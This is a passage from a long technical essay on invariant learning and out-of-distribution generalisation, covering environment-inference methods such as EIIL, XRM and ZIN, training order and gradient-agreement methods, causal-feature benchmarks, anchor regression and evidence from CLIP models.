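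Another dataset, GQA, includes up to three rewordings for about 17% of its training questions. Teney and colleagues made four environments, each containing one wording of every question. With 6,000 training examples, this split raised accuracy from 28.4% to 32.9%, whereas adding the rewordings to a single pooled training set lowered it to 27.7%. With 188,000 examples the gain shrank to one point, from 44.0% to 45.0%, and on the full dataset it was imperceptible.

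A third experiment came closest to Bottou's advice by treating two separately collected datasets, VQA v2 and Visual Genome, as two environments instead of merging them. Accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 63.3% to 63.8%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If no column offers a good division, one can try to recover one from the pool. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, that makes use of a model's reliance on a shortcut:

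1. Train a reference classifier on the pool with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference classifier's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Draw an environment for each example from its probability.
4. Train a new model on the two environments, using IRMv1 or group DRO.

The penalty depends on how the loss changes when every score is multiplied by slightly more than 1. With two classes, this lowers the loss on examples that the reference classifier gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. The penalty is largest when these effects do not cancel within an environment, so the best division in step 2 puts the classifier's correct predictions in one environment and its mistakes in the other. If the classifier follows colour, this is the division in the last row of the first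 table.

On coloured digits, EIIL with IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRMv1 with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. EIIL's advantage over the original environments is about one standard deviation between runs. On Waterbirds, which contains pictures of land and water birds on mostly matching backgrounds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%.

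These results depend on the reference classifier relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits, which controls how well shape predicts the label. When more than 20% were flipped, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRMv1 with the original environments. When less than 10% were flipped, ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed because it split the images by whether their shape matched the label, which made the stable feature look unstable.

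On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference classifier that was not fully trained. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as the background, first. But the user then has to decide when to stop training, usually by using a validation set in which people have labelled the groups. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without such a set is 64.5%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

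Their own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), avoids the need for these labels. It trains two classifiers that reinforce each other's mistakes:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, one for each classifier.
2. At every training step, update each classifier on its own half and let it predict the labels of the other half.
3. Where a prediction disagrees with the current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with confidence. For two classes the probability is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence. It is 0 at 50% confidence and 0.8 at 90%.
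4. Repeat until training converges. Among the hyperparameter settings tried, keep the pair of classifiers with the most changed labels at the end.
5. Return to the original labels. Put every example that either classifier gets wrong in one environment and all the others in the second.

A classifier that trains on a photo of a land bird over water can memorise the photo's label, but one that has never seen the photo will probably go by the background and predict "water bird". XRM then changes the label to "water bird", and the classifier that trains on the photo learns to associate water with water birds even more strongly. Both classifiers end up predicting mainly from the background, and their mistakes identify the birds in unusual surroundings.

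Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with the environments XRM found on Waterbirds, a set of celebrity photographs and two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for groups labelled by people and 67.7% when the class labels served as the groups. On coloured digits, it was 69.7% with XRM's environments, 10.1% with the original environments and 9.9% with the class labels. The original environments did not help group DRO because colour is a good predictor in both of them, whereas XRM can isolate the images whose colour predicts the wrong label.

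The gains were smaller on five DomainBed datasets of natural and drawn images, where Pezeshki and colleagues used CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across environments. CORAL averaged 64.2% accuracy with the original environments and 62.8% with XRM's, compared with 61.1% for ERM.

### Why the pool is not enough

Neither method can succeed on every dataset, because pooled data alone cannot identify the stable features, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN*. They show that for a pool generated by one process, a second process produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features, including some that were spurious in the first, as was the case with Worlds A and B.

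Lin and colleagues tested this on two versions of the coloured digits, the usual CMNIST and MCOLOR. In MCOLOR, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both training environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When each version's training environments are pooled, the two versions have the same distribution. In each test environment, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

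| Test accuracy (%) | CMNIST (shape is stable) | MCOLOR (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only the method that received the environment labels did well on both. This experiment directly supports Bottou's claim that pooling data can destroy the evidence of which correlations are stable.

The inference methods get around the theorem by assuming either that a reference classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature (EIIL) or that networks learn that feature fastest (XRM). Pezeshki and colleagues tested the XRM assumption on four versions of the coloured digits, in all of which colour is the easier feature to learn. The first two rows of the table have the same pooled distribution, and so do the last two.

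| Match rates in the pool | Stable feature | ERM (%) | XRM with group DRO (%) | Stable feature alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM did better when shape was stable, and ERM did better when colour was. So the user has to know from some other source whether to distrust the easy feature. Distrusting it is reasonable for animals and their backgrounds, but the easy feature can also be the stable one.

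Lin and colleagues propose using extra information recorded with each example, such as its date or location. Their method, ZIN, learns a function that assigns examples to environments from this information alone. The function is trained to find the division for which separate classifiers for each environment would reduce the loss most, while the model learns features for which separate classifiers would bring little benefit. Because the division depends only on the extra information, it cannot sort examples by label or colour unless that information reveals them. Lin and colleagues derive conditions on the extra information under which ZIN identifies the stable features, so a date column can be worth keeping even if nobody yet knows how to divide the dates into environments.

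### Which differences should count

Researchers who divide data by date or hospital assume that the relation of interest should hold across dates or hospitals. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) connects this choice to a philosophical problem. In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations, but this definition does not specify which transformations are admissible.

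In physics, which quantities count as invariant depends on which transformations are allowed. In classical mechanics, a rigid rod has the same length for every observer. Special relativity allows a different set of transformations between moving observers, under which the length varies but the space-time interval, a combination of distance and time, stays the same. Nozick thought that nobody could list the admissible transformations in advance. Scientists discover them along with the facts, and a discovery about either may force them to revise the other.

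The pneumonia classifier's failure at new hospitals showed that differences between hospitals mattered. A team with one fixed dataset cannot discover differences this way, so it has to choose its environments based on what it already knows about the subject.

James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that the claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete until one says which changes the relation holds under. In the river model, the relation between rainfall and the river's height still holds with a new gauge, but it would not hold if the river were dammed. On this view, a team should name the changes its model has to withstand before looking for environments that contain them.

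In *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It* (2014), Federica Russo described how social scientists test invariance when they cannot run experiments. They divide a population into subpopulations and check whether a relation holds in each. She concluded that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the subpopulations, because defining the population and its relevant parts is a major challenge of the research. Lopez-Paz agrees, and calls the lack of a recipe a central obstacle to out-of-distribution generalisation. Researchers who ask which variables belong in the law, instead of which environments to compare, face the same difficulty, because they still have to decide which variables are relevant.

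Time is not always a suitable basis for environments, although Bottou gives it as an example of a difference worth recording. Lopez-Paz advises against using it for a model that keeps learning from its users, because the model would discard a real pattern as spurious if it first appeared last month and was absent from earlier months. He suggests using unrelated groups of users instead.

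## Whether the order of training matters

A team that has divided its data into environments still has to decide whether each minibatch should mix examples from all of them or come from a single one. Both options preserve the record of which environment each example came from, so Bottou's objection to pooling is not a reason to prefer either.

### Why practitioners randomise the order

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues note in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) that the usual theory of stochastic gradient descent treats the gradient on a minibatch as an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all the data. This holds if every example is equally likely to appear in any batch, which is not the case when the data are sorted.

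Sorted data also cause forgetting, the loss of what a model learned from earlier data. Suppose a linear regression in the original river model trains on the environment with gauge scale 10 until it converges, and then on the one with scale 20. It ends at the best fit for the second environment, 0.0025·X₁ + 0.0499·X₂, regardless of the earlier training. Its error in the first environment rises from 0.01 after the first phase to 0.50 after the second, compared with 0.29 for the pooled fit. The final fit also relies on the gauge, so training on one environment after another does not produce invariance.

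Long blocks cause this problem, but single-environment batches need not. If the algorithm picks one of several equally large environments at random for each batch, the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the pooled gradient, only noisier, because all the examples in the batch share the peculiarities of one environment. Mixing environments within each batch reduces this noise, which is normally an advantage.

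### A problem in which separate batches help

Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study a problem in which the noise is useful. The task, called matrix sensing, is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements. Each measurement multiplies the entries of the matrix by known random weights X and adds up the products, which is written ⟨X, A⟩ for a matrix A. In environment e the label is

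y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A_e⟩

The matrix A* is the same in every environment, while A_e varies between environments and has a nonzero average. Both have low rank, so a few patterns determine each of them. The model stores its estimate as U·Uᵀ, and training adjusts U, starting from a tiny multiple of the identity matrix.

Xu and colleagues compare two ways of training with the same loss and no invariance penalty. In the first, each batch comes from a single randomly chosen environment and the steps are large. Under their conditions, this method recovers A* with probability above 99%, up to an error that shrinks as the batches grow.

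When each batch mixes examples from all environments, the estimate can approach A* plus the average of A_e, so the model learns both signals. This has been proved for one such case, assuming large batches. In that case, the estimate is never close to A* during training, so stopping earlier would not help. In a simulation with small mixed batches, the estimate stayed far from both A* and this sum.

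### How the varying signal cancels

A version with one fixed and one varying number shows the mechanism. Let the label be X₁ + s·X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and s depends on the environment. The model predicts r²·X₁ + q²·X₂, with r and q both starting at 0.001. With a step size η that absorbs a factor of 2, gradient descent on the squared error gives

r ← r · [1 + η(1 − r²)]

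q ← q · [1 + η(s − q²)]

While r and q are small, each step multiplies r by about 1 + η and q by about 1 + ηs. Let s be 1 − M in half of the environments and 1 + M in the other half, as in Xu and colleagues' simulations. The average of s is 1, so with large mixed batches q grows as fast as r, and both end up near 1. With alternating single-environment batches, the outcome depends on M and η.

| Batches | Multipliers of q | Change in q over two steps | Change in r over two steps |
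|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, η = 0.05 | 1.05 and 1.05 | × 1.10 | × 1.10 |
| Alternating, M = 10, η = 0.05 | 0.55 and 1.55 | × 0.85 | × 1.10 |
| Alternating, M = 10, η = 0.01 | 0.91 and 1.11 | × 1.01 | × 1.02 |
| Alternating, M = 5, η = 0.05 | 0.80 and 1.30 | × 1.04 | × 1.10 |

In the second row, the multipliers average 1.05, but their product is below 1. A fall of 45% followed by a rise of 55% leaves q about 15% lower, so the varying signal shrinks towards zero while the fixed one grows. With small steps, the multipliers are too close to 1 for this to happen, and alternating batches behave much like mixed ones.

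The product is below 1 if η·(M² − 1) is greater than 2, which means M above 6.4 at η = 0.05. But if M exceeds about 29 at this step size, each low step overshoots zero so far that q grows again, with alternating signs.

The effect also depends on how the model stores its estimate. If the model used an ordinary coefficient b in place of q², each step would add η(s − b) to b instead of multiplying it. With M = 10 and η = 0.05, b would eventually swing between 0.74 and 1.26, with an average of 1. An ordinary linear regression would therefore still learn the varying signal, regardless of how its batches were arranged.

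### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the fixed and varying signals occupy nearly perpendicular directions, and that the varying signal keeps the same directions in every environment and changes mainly in strength. It also requires training to start from a very small U, use large batches and stop after a set number of steps. Two quantities, M₁ and M₂, describe the varying signal's strength relative to a fixed signal of strength 1. M₁ is an upper bound on the absolute value of this strength in any environment. M₂ is a lower bound on the ratio of its variance across environments to 1 plus the absolute value of its mean.

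The step size must lie between 24/M₂ and 1/(64·M₁). Such a step size exists only if M₂ is more than 1,536 times M₁. Since a variance cannot exceed the square of the largest absolute value, M₁ itself must then be above 1,536. The varying signal must therefore be allowed to reach more than 1,500 times the strength of the fixed one. For the two strengths 1 − M and 1 + M, M has to exceed about 3,070.

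Xu and colleagues' simulations succeed with far weaker signals. With 100 × 100 matrices, one fixed pattern, one varying pattern and a step size of 0.05, the varying signal no longer grew noticeably once M reached about 5, where its strengths are −4 and 6. The theorem does not cover this case, since it would require a step size both above 1.92 and below 0.0026. The theorem shows that the mechanism can work, but its constants do not predict when it will.

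At M = 5, the simulation's success probably also depends on when training stops. In the one-dimensional version, q still grows at this value of M, but more slowly than r. After 200 alternating steps, r² is within 1% of its target, while q² is below 0.003. Several hundred more steps would raise q² to between 0.27 and 0.45, depending on which environment came last.

A more serious limit is that the varying signal has to change sign. If s is positive in every training environment, every multiplier of a small q is above 1, and no order of training makes q shrink. But the colour in Colored MNIST indicates the same label in both training environments, and the gauge scales of 10 and 20 are both positive. IRM is meant for such cases, where a correlation varies in strength during training and reverses only later.

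Xu and colleagues extend the proof to a two-layer neural network whose units square their inputs. The modified algorithm requires the size of the combined signal in each environment, although they expect an estimate to be enough. They do not test the algorithm on the kinds of networks used for images or text.

### Agreement between gradients

Other methods keep the gradients from different environments separate and compare them. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that averaging gradients encourages "patchwork" solutions, which combine a different shortcut for each environment. They illustrate this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with solutions marked by red arrows and the other with handwritten answers. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by learning to read the two kinds of marks, without learning chess.

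The proposed remedy, the AND-mask, computes one gradient per environment and changes a weight only if enough of them agree on the direction. With ten environments and a threshold of 0.8, at least nine must agree. In a synthetic task with a complicated shared pattern and simple shortcuts that differed between environments, the AND-mask was the only method tested to reach perfect accuracy on new data. IRM predictably failed because a single rule based on the shortcuts classified all the training environments perfectly and so satisfied its constraint.

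The AND-mask compares only the signs of the gradients, so it can miss a shortcut that varies in strength. If training in the original river model starts from zero and takes small steps, the gradients in both environments raise the weight on the gauge until it reaches about 0.05, the best value for scale 20. The gradients then have opposite signs, so the mask freezes the weight. By this point the gauge explains nearly all of the river's height in the scale-20 environment, so the weight on rainfall stops growing too. The model ends up predicting roughly 0.05·X₂, which ignores rainfall.

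Fish, a method from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards gradients that point in similar directions. It does so through the order of training:

```
repeat:
    copy the weights θ to θ′
    for each training environment, in random order:
        draw a minibatch from that environment
        θ′ = θ′ − α · (gradient of the minibatch loss at θ′)
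    θ = θ + ε · (θ′ − θ)
```

To see why this works, take two environments with gradients g₁ and g₂ and matrices of second derivatives H₁ and H₂. After a step on the first environment, the gradient in the second is approximately g₂ − α·H₂·g₁. In the opposite order, the later gradient is g₁ − α·H₁·g₂. Averaged over the two orders, the combined update is

−α·(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2)·∇(g₁·g₂)

The first term is ordinary training on both environments. The second moves the weights towards values where the two environments' gradients have a larger dot product, so a step that helps in one environment also helps in the other. Fish avoids the second derivatives needed to compute this term directly.

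Shi and colleagues also ran Fish with randomly grouped batches instead of single-environment ones. The rest of the algorithm stayed the same, so this directly tests whether separating batches by environment matters when training neural networks.

| Test accuracy (%) | Fish, one environment per batch | Fish, random batches | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, 10 environments | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
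| Satellite images (FMoW) | 34.3 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

The coloured shapes are squares and ovals. Each training environment has its own pair of colours, one for each shape, while colours are assigned at random in the test data. Accuracy was perfect when each environment had separate batches, but no better than guessing when the data were shuffled together. ERM needed 40 environments to reach 95% on this task, presumably because memorising 80 colours is harder than learning the shapes.

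On the other datasets the effect is small. Random batches did 0.1 points better than separate ones on VLCS, although Shi and colleagues write that they did worse on every dataset. The gap on satellite images is within the variation between runs. Separate batches helped by about two points on PACS and Office-Home, although on PACS this only brought Fish level with ERM. On camera-trap pictures, Fish scored below ERM, with a macro F1 of 22.0 against 25.1 in Shi and colleagues' own runs. They attribute this to the large number of environments, 324 camera locations.

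*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) computes the variance of single-example gradients for each weight within each environment, and penalises differences in this variance between environments. Part of this penalty equals the difference in squared error between environments, so Fishr resembles risk extrapolation and probably shares its weakness when some environments are noisier than others.

Their comparison on DomainBed covers all three methods, with hyperparameters chosen on the test environment:

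| Accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| IRMv1 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 69.0 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 70.3 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 71.1 |

The AND-mask barely improved on ERM on Colored MNIST, which fits its failure in the river model. Fishr did best in both columns, but its lead over ERM outside Colored MNIST is only 0.6 points. When Shi and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the training environments instead, Fish averaged 67.1% over all seven datasets and ERM averaged 67.0%.

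Another problem with the AND-mask is that training stalls in "dead zones", where too many gradients disagree. *SAND-mask* (2021) also takes into account how closely the gradients agree in size, which allows a lower threshold for agreement in sign. In Ramé and colleagues' comparison it averaged 67.2% over all seven datasets, slightly below the original mask's 67.5%.

### Keeping the labels while mixing the batches

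Most of these methods do not need single-environment steps. IRMv1, the AND-mask and Fishr can work with a randomly ordered batch that contains every environment, as long as each example carries its environment label. Each method groups the batch by environment, computes a loss or gradient for each environment at the same weights, and compares them. Fish is the exception because it relies on successive single-environment steps.

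A team can therefore randomise the order by default and still use these methods, but it needs a separate reason to delete the source labels. Single-environment batches are worth trying when a shortcut is likely to reverse between training environments. The choice of batching is then a hyperparameter, like λ, that the team can test on an environment left out of training.

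## When the stable relation is the wrong one to use

The invariant predictor is usually less accurate than the ERM predictor on the training environments, and it may also be less accurate in many new ones. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how much the new environments differ from the training ones, and on how much harm a failure in the worst of them would do.

### The break-even point

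In Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor whenever the share p of wrongly coloured images is below 0.25. Even if colour's error rate rose from the training average of 15% to 24%, a team would still do better to keep colour than to discard it.

Suppose most future environments resemble the training ones, so that colour is right 85% of the time, but a fraction r are reversed like the test environment, where it is right 10% of the time. The colour rule's expected accuracy is 85% − r · 75%, which is above the digit rule's 75% as long as r is below about 13%. If one environment in ten is reversed, the colour rule averages 77.5%. It beats the digit rule by 10 points in nine environments and loses by 65 points in the tenth, which alone determines the worst-case risk.

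Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, accepts in his recent defence of invariance that a system modelling the true process behind the data could have a higher training error than one modelling spurious correlations. He borrows Nozick's distinction between a description's breadth, the range of circumstances in which it applies, and its depth, how much information it gives about any one of them. Increasing one may reduce the other.

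### Causal features on sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predictors built on the causes of a target do better in new environments. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to group the features. A feature was "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The "arguably causal" group included these features and those with a plausible or two-way influence, while "anti-causal" features were effects of the target. In predicting diabetes, for example, education is causal and high blood pressure is anti-causal. Obesity is arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.

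The main comparison included about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to the margin of error, and models using the arguably causal features came second. Using every feature did not increase the drop in accuracy between environments, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller than with causal features alone. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones always improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and four related methods, which could run on eight of the tasks, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

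The causal sets were often very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The theory requires all the direct causes, and these sets are unlikely to contain them. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, but some are almost the same as the full set (39 of 40 features for sepsis), so a near tie is not very informative. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, but conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for such data and that proponents of causal methods should provide real datasets on which these methods succeed.

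As a possible explanation for the result, they also argue that if every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all, so one should approximate it using all the features. This is right under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs, but it fails if the weights also depend on the label. For example, the two environments of World A are positive reweightings of each other, yet the best rule follows the shape in the first and the background in the second.

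### Were the shifts the right kind?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering, so Nastl and Hardt had compared unstable causal features with stable non-causal ones.

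To show when the result would reverse, they simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

with s = 1 in training. A regression on both x and r predicted better than one on x alone when s stayed at 1, and worse when s became −1. If r is uncorrelated with x, the extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the first regression and to s² for the second, so the break-even point is s = ½. The unstable relation must lose half its strength before it pays to drop r. However, the equation as written makes r a cause of y, so the simulation supports using stable features, whether or not they are causes.

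Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden variables that affect both the features and the label. In their example, Y rises with X within each environment, but a hidden variable shifts the environments so that the pooled data slope downwards. Ordinary regression, IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO all learned the downward slope. The environments barely overlapped in X, so there were few shared values at which to apply IRM's condition. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the upward slope. On this view, non-causal features help because some of them are proxies for the hidden variable.

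On tabular benchmarks, boosted decision trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. IRM also gained from extra features, rising from 61.2% to 64.9%, but a plain neural network reached 73.3% with all features. These are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, which disadvantages a method as sensitive to λ as IRM. The paper's theorem in favour of environment-specific predictors is also too strong. It implies that features carry as much information about the label in the pooled data as within environments, but a relation that is clear in every environment can disappear in the pooled data because a hidden variable cancels it.

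A third reply concerns benchmarks in general. On many of them, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with this pattern cannot test whether a model relies on spurious correlations. In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that relies more on colour does better in training and in any new environment with p below 0.25, and does worse only when p is above 0.25. They found the pattern in most of the benchmarks they audited. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image and text data, so it does not show whether the same is true of Nastl and Hardt's tables.

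Average accuracy on a test set can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set. The search was designed to find these groups, so their size is not an estimate of how often a new environment will look like one.

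Causal or invariant features have done better where somebody intervened on the other features. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted gene activity after experimenters had altered a non-causal predictor, and using an invariant subset of the inputs led to less severe mistakes than pooling. In the lung-cancer case study of *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model using smoking, diet and lung volume slightly outperformed one without lung volume on a second observational study, but the model without lung volume better predicted the results of a randomised trial. When *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to clinical data, specialised methods beat ERM significantly only if the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they performed poorly.

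### When stability does not last

A stable relation is unreliable if the process that produces the label changes. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, for which each American state has its own eligibility rules. If two training states share a rule, the relation between income and eligibility is the same in both but wrong in a third state with a different rule, even though income is a cause of eligibility in all three. Nastl and Hardt give the example of class sizes, which had a marked effect on teaching outcomes in Tennessee but a much smaller one in California. They add that social scientists expect causal relations to vary in this way.

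The meaning of the label can also change. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A model trained on records from many hospitals before that year would have found the same relation between age and diagnosis wherever the old threshold applied. Comparing hospitals could not have revealed the coming change, because it affected them all at once.

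Another problem arises when the features are effects of the label, as symptoms are effects of an illness. The X-ray sign described earlier, which appears in 80% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones, does not meet IRM's definition of invariance. A predictor that ignores the sign also fails, because the proportion of infected patients differs between hospitals. No function of the sign satisfies IRM's constraint, even though the relation from illness to sign is stable.

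The right response is to keep that relation and adjust for the local infection rate. The sign multiplies the odds of infection by 8 everywhere, so a hospital that knows its own rate can calculate how likely a patient with the sign is to be infected. A hospital that doesn't know its rate can work it out from unlabelled scans. If 24% of patients show the sign, the infection rate must be 20%, because 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%.

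### Probable shifts

Some methods look for a middle course between average and worst-case performance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws from a distribution. The objective, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains it, is a risk that the predictor stays below with a chosen probability α:

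minimise t over f and t

subject to: P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

If one environment in ten reverses the colours, the colour rule achieves t = 0.15 at α = 0.9, and the digit rule achieves 0.25. At α = 0.95, the colour rule's t rises to 0.90, so the digit rule is better. The user's choice of α therefore determines how rare a failure must be before the method may ignore it.

The distribution of risks has to be estimated from the training environments, and there are usually few of them. With two, the colour rule's errors are 10% and 20%. A normal curve fitted to these has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. Its estimated quantile exceeds the digit rule's 25% error when α is above about 0.92, so a cautious user would choose the digit. But the same curve puts an error of 90% more than ten standard deviations above the mean, so the method would badly underestimate the danger even though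 it led to the right choice.

### Limited shifts

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed for linear models, limits the size of the shift instead of its probability. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a balance between using all features and using only causal ones. If the recorded "anchor" is simply the environment, the method minimises

average of (residual − its environment's mean residual)² + γ · average of (environment's mean residual)²

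With γ = 1 the two terms add up to ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalises rules whose predictions are too high in some environments and too low in others.

A variant of the river model shows the effect. Let the gauge have the same scale everywhere but a zero mark that differs from place to place:

X₂ = Y + s + noise

The offset s is +1 in one training environment and −1 in the other, and all noise has variance 1. Minimising the objective gives a weight of 1/(2 + γ) to the gauge and the rest to the rainfall. The resulting linear rule also has the lowest worst-case error of any linear rule when offsets can be as large as √γ in either direction.

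| Rule | Weight on gauge | Error at s = ±1 | Error at s = ±3 | Error at s = ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Invariant rule | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromise beats both extremes when the offsets are 3, three times those in training. In similar simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features had the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

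The protection covers only shifts in averages. In the original river model, where the gauge's scale varies, every variable has a mean of zero in every environment, so the second term is zero for any linear rule and γ makes no difference.

### Adapting the unstable features

Colour is highly informative in Colored MNIST's test environment, because the reversed colour rule would be 90% accurate there. A learner only needs to find out that the relation has reversed. In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed using unlabelled data from the new environment to do this. According to Reddy and colleagues, the proposal requires stable and unstable features to be independent given the label.

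Colored MNIST meets that requirement and illustrates how such an adjustment can work. The digit rule is right 75% of the time. If colour disagrees with the label with probability p, it agrees with the digit rule in 0.75·(1 − p) + 0.25·p = 0.75 − 0.5·p of the images. In the test environment they agree in 30% of images, so p = 0.9. With 1,000 unlabelled images, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03. The learner can then reverse the colour rule and raise its accuracy from 75% to 90% without any new labels.

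The calculation still depends on the digit staying 75% reliable. If its reliability fell to 60% in the new environment, colour and digit would agree in 42% of the images, and the learner would estimate p at 0.66. It would then use the digit instead of the reversed colour, and its accuracy would be 60% rather than 90%. Reddy and colleagues also note that ERM remained competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method on a real medical dataset not built for this problem.

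## Whether broad training data make explicit invariance unnecessary

Most of the methods described so far use a handful of environments, often only two. A model pretrained on text or pictures from the public web has data from a vast number of sites. Some cows in that data stand on beaches, so ordinary ERM might learn that the background is unreliable. Lopez-Paz calls this the "scaling hypothesis" and treats it as the main objection to his case for invariance. On this view, a large enough dataset would include every correlation in every environment, so the model would need no explicit principle of invariance.

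He replies that new environments keep appearing, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution. This answers the claim that data can cover everything, but not the weaker claim that broad data cover enough conditions for ERM to do well in most new environments.

### What more data change

Suppose World A had thousands of countries instead of two. Shape still matches the label in 85% of pictures in every country, while the background's match rate varies by country. When the two features disagree, the best rule for the pooled data depends only on the average of those varying rates. ERM follows the shape if the average is 60% and the background if it is 90%. In the second case, another million pictures from the same mix of countries would only make the estimate of that 90% more precise.

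Broader training data therefore help if they weaken the average correlation, but a larger collection does not necessarily do this. Pooled training learns whatever average correlation remains, as in the matrix problem of Xu and colleagues.

Broad data help more directly when the input determines the label, as a clear picture of a cow does, because they cover more kinds of input. Even then, a few counterexamples to a misleading pattern may not stop a network from relying on it. In his book *The Invariance Principle* (2026), Lopez-Paz suggests that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most training examples and memorise the minority that contradict it. Such a network could correctly label every training picture of a cow on a beach and still misclassify a new one.

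Finally, if the input reveals which source it came from, ERM can learn a different rule for each source. This carries the same risk as the date stamps in World A.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of the variety of training data from the effect of its volume. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, on different mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, keeping the total amount of data about the same. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of objects. All the models had seen photographs of these objects, but only the last model in the table had seen sketches of them.

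| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs and sketches of other possible answers | 19.2 |
| Photographs and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 27.1 |
| All styles, with sketches of other possible answers | 28.1 |
| All styles, with sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
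| All styles, with sketches of the tested objects | 44.3 |

Variety alone raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, which supports the counter-argument, but 30.1% is still well below 44.3%. Even the varied mixtures failed on quickdraw pictures, which are very rough line drawings.

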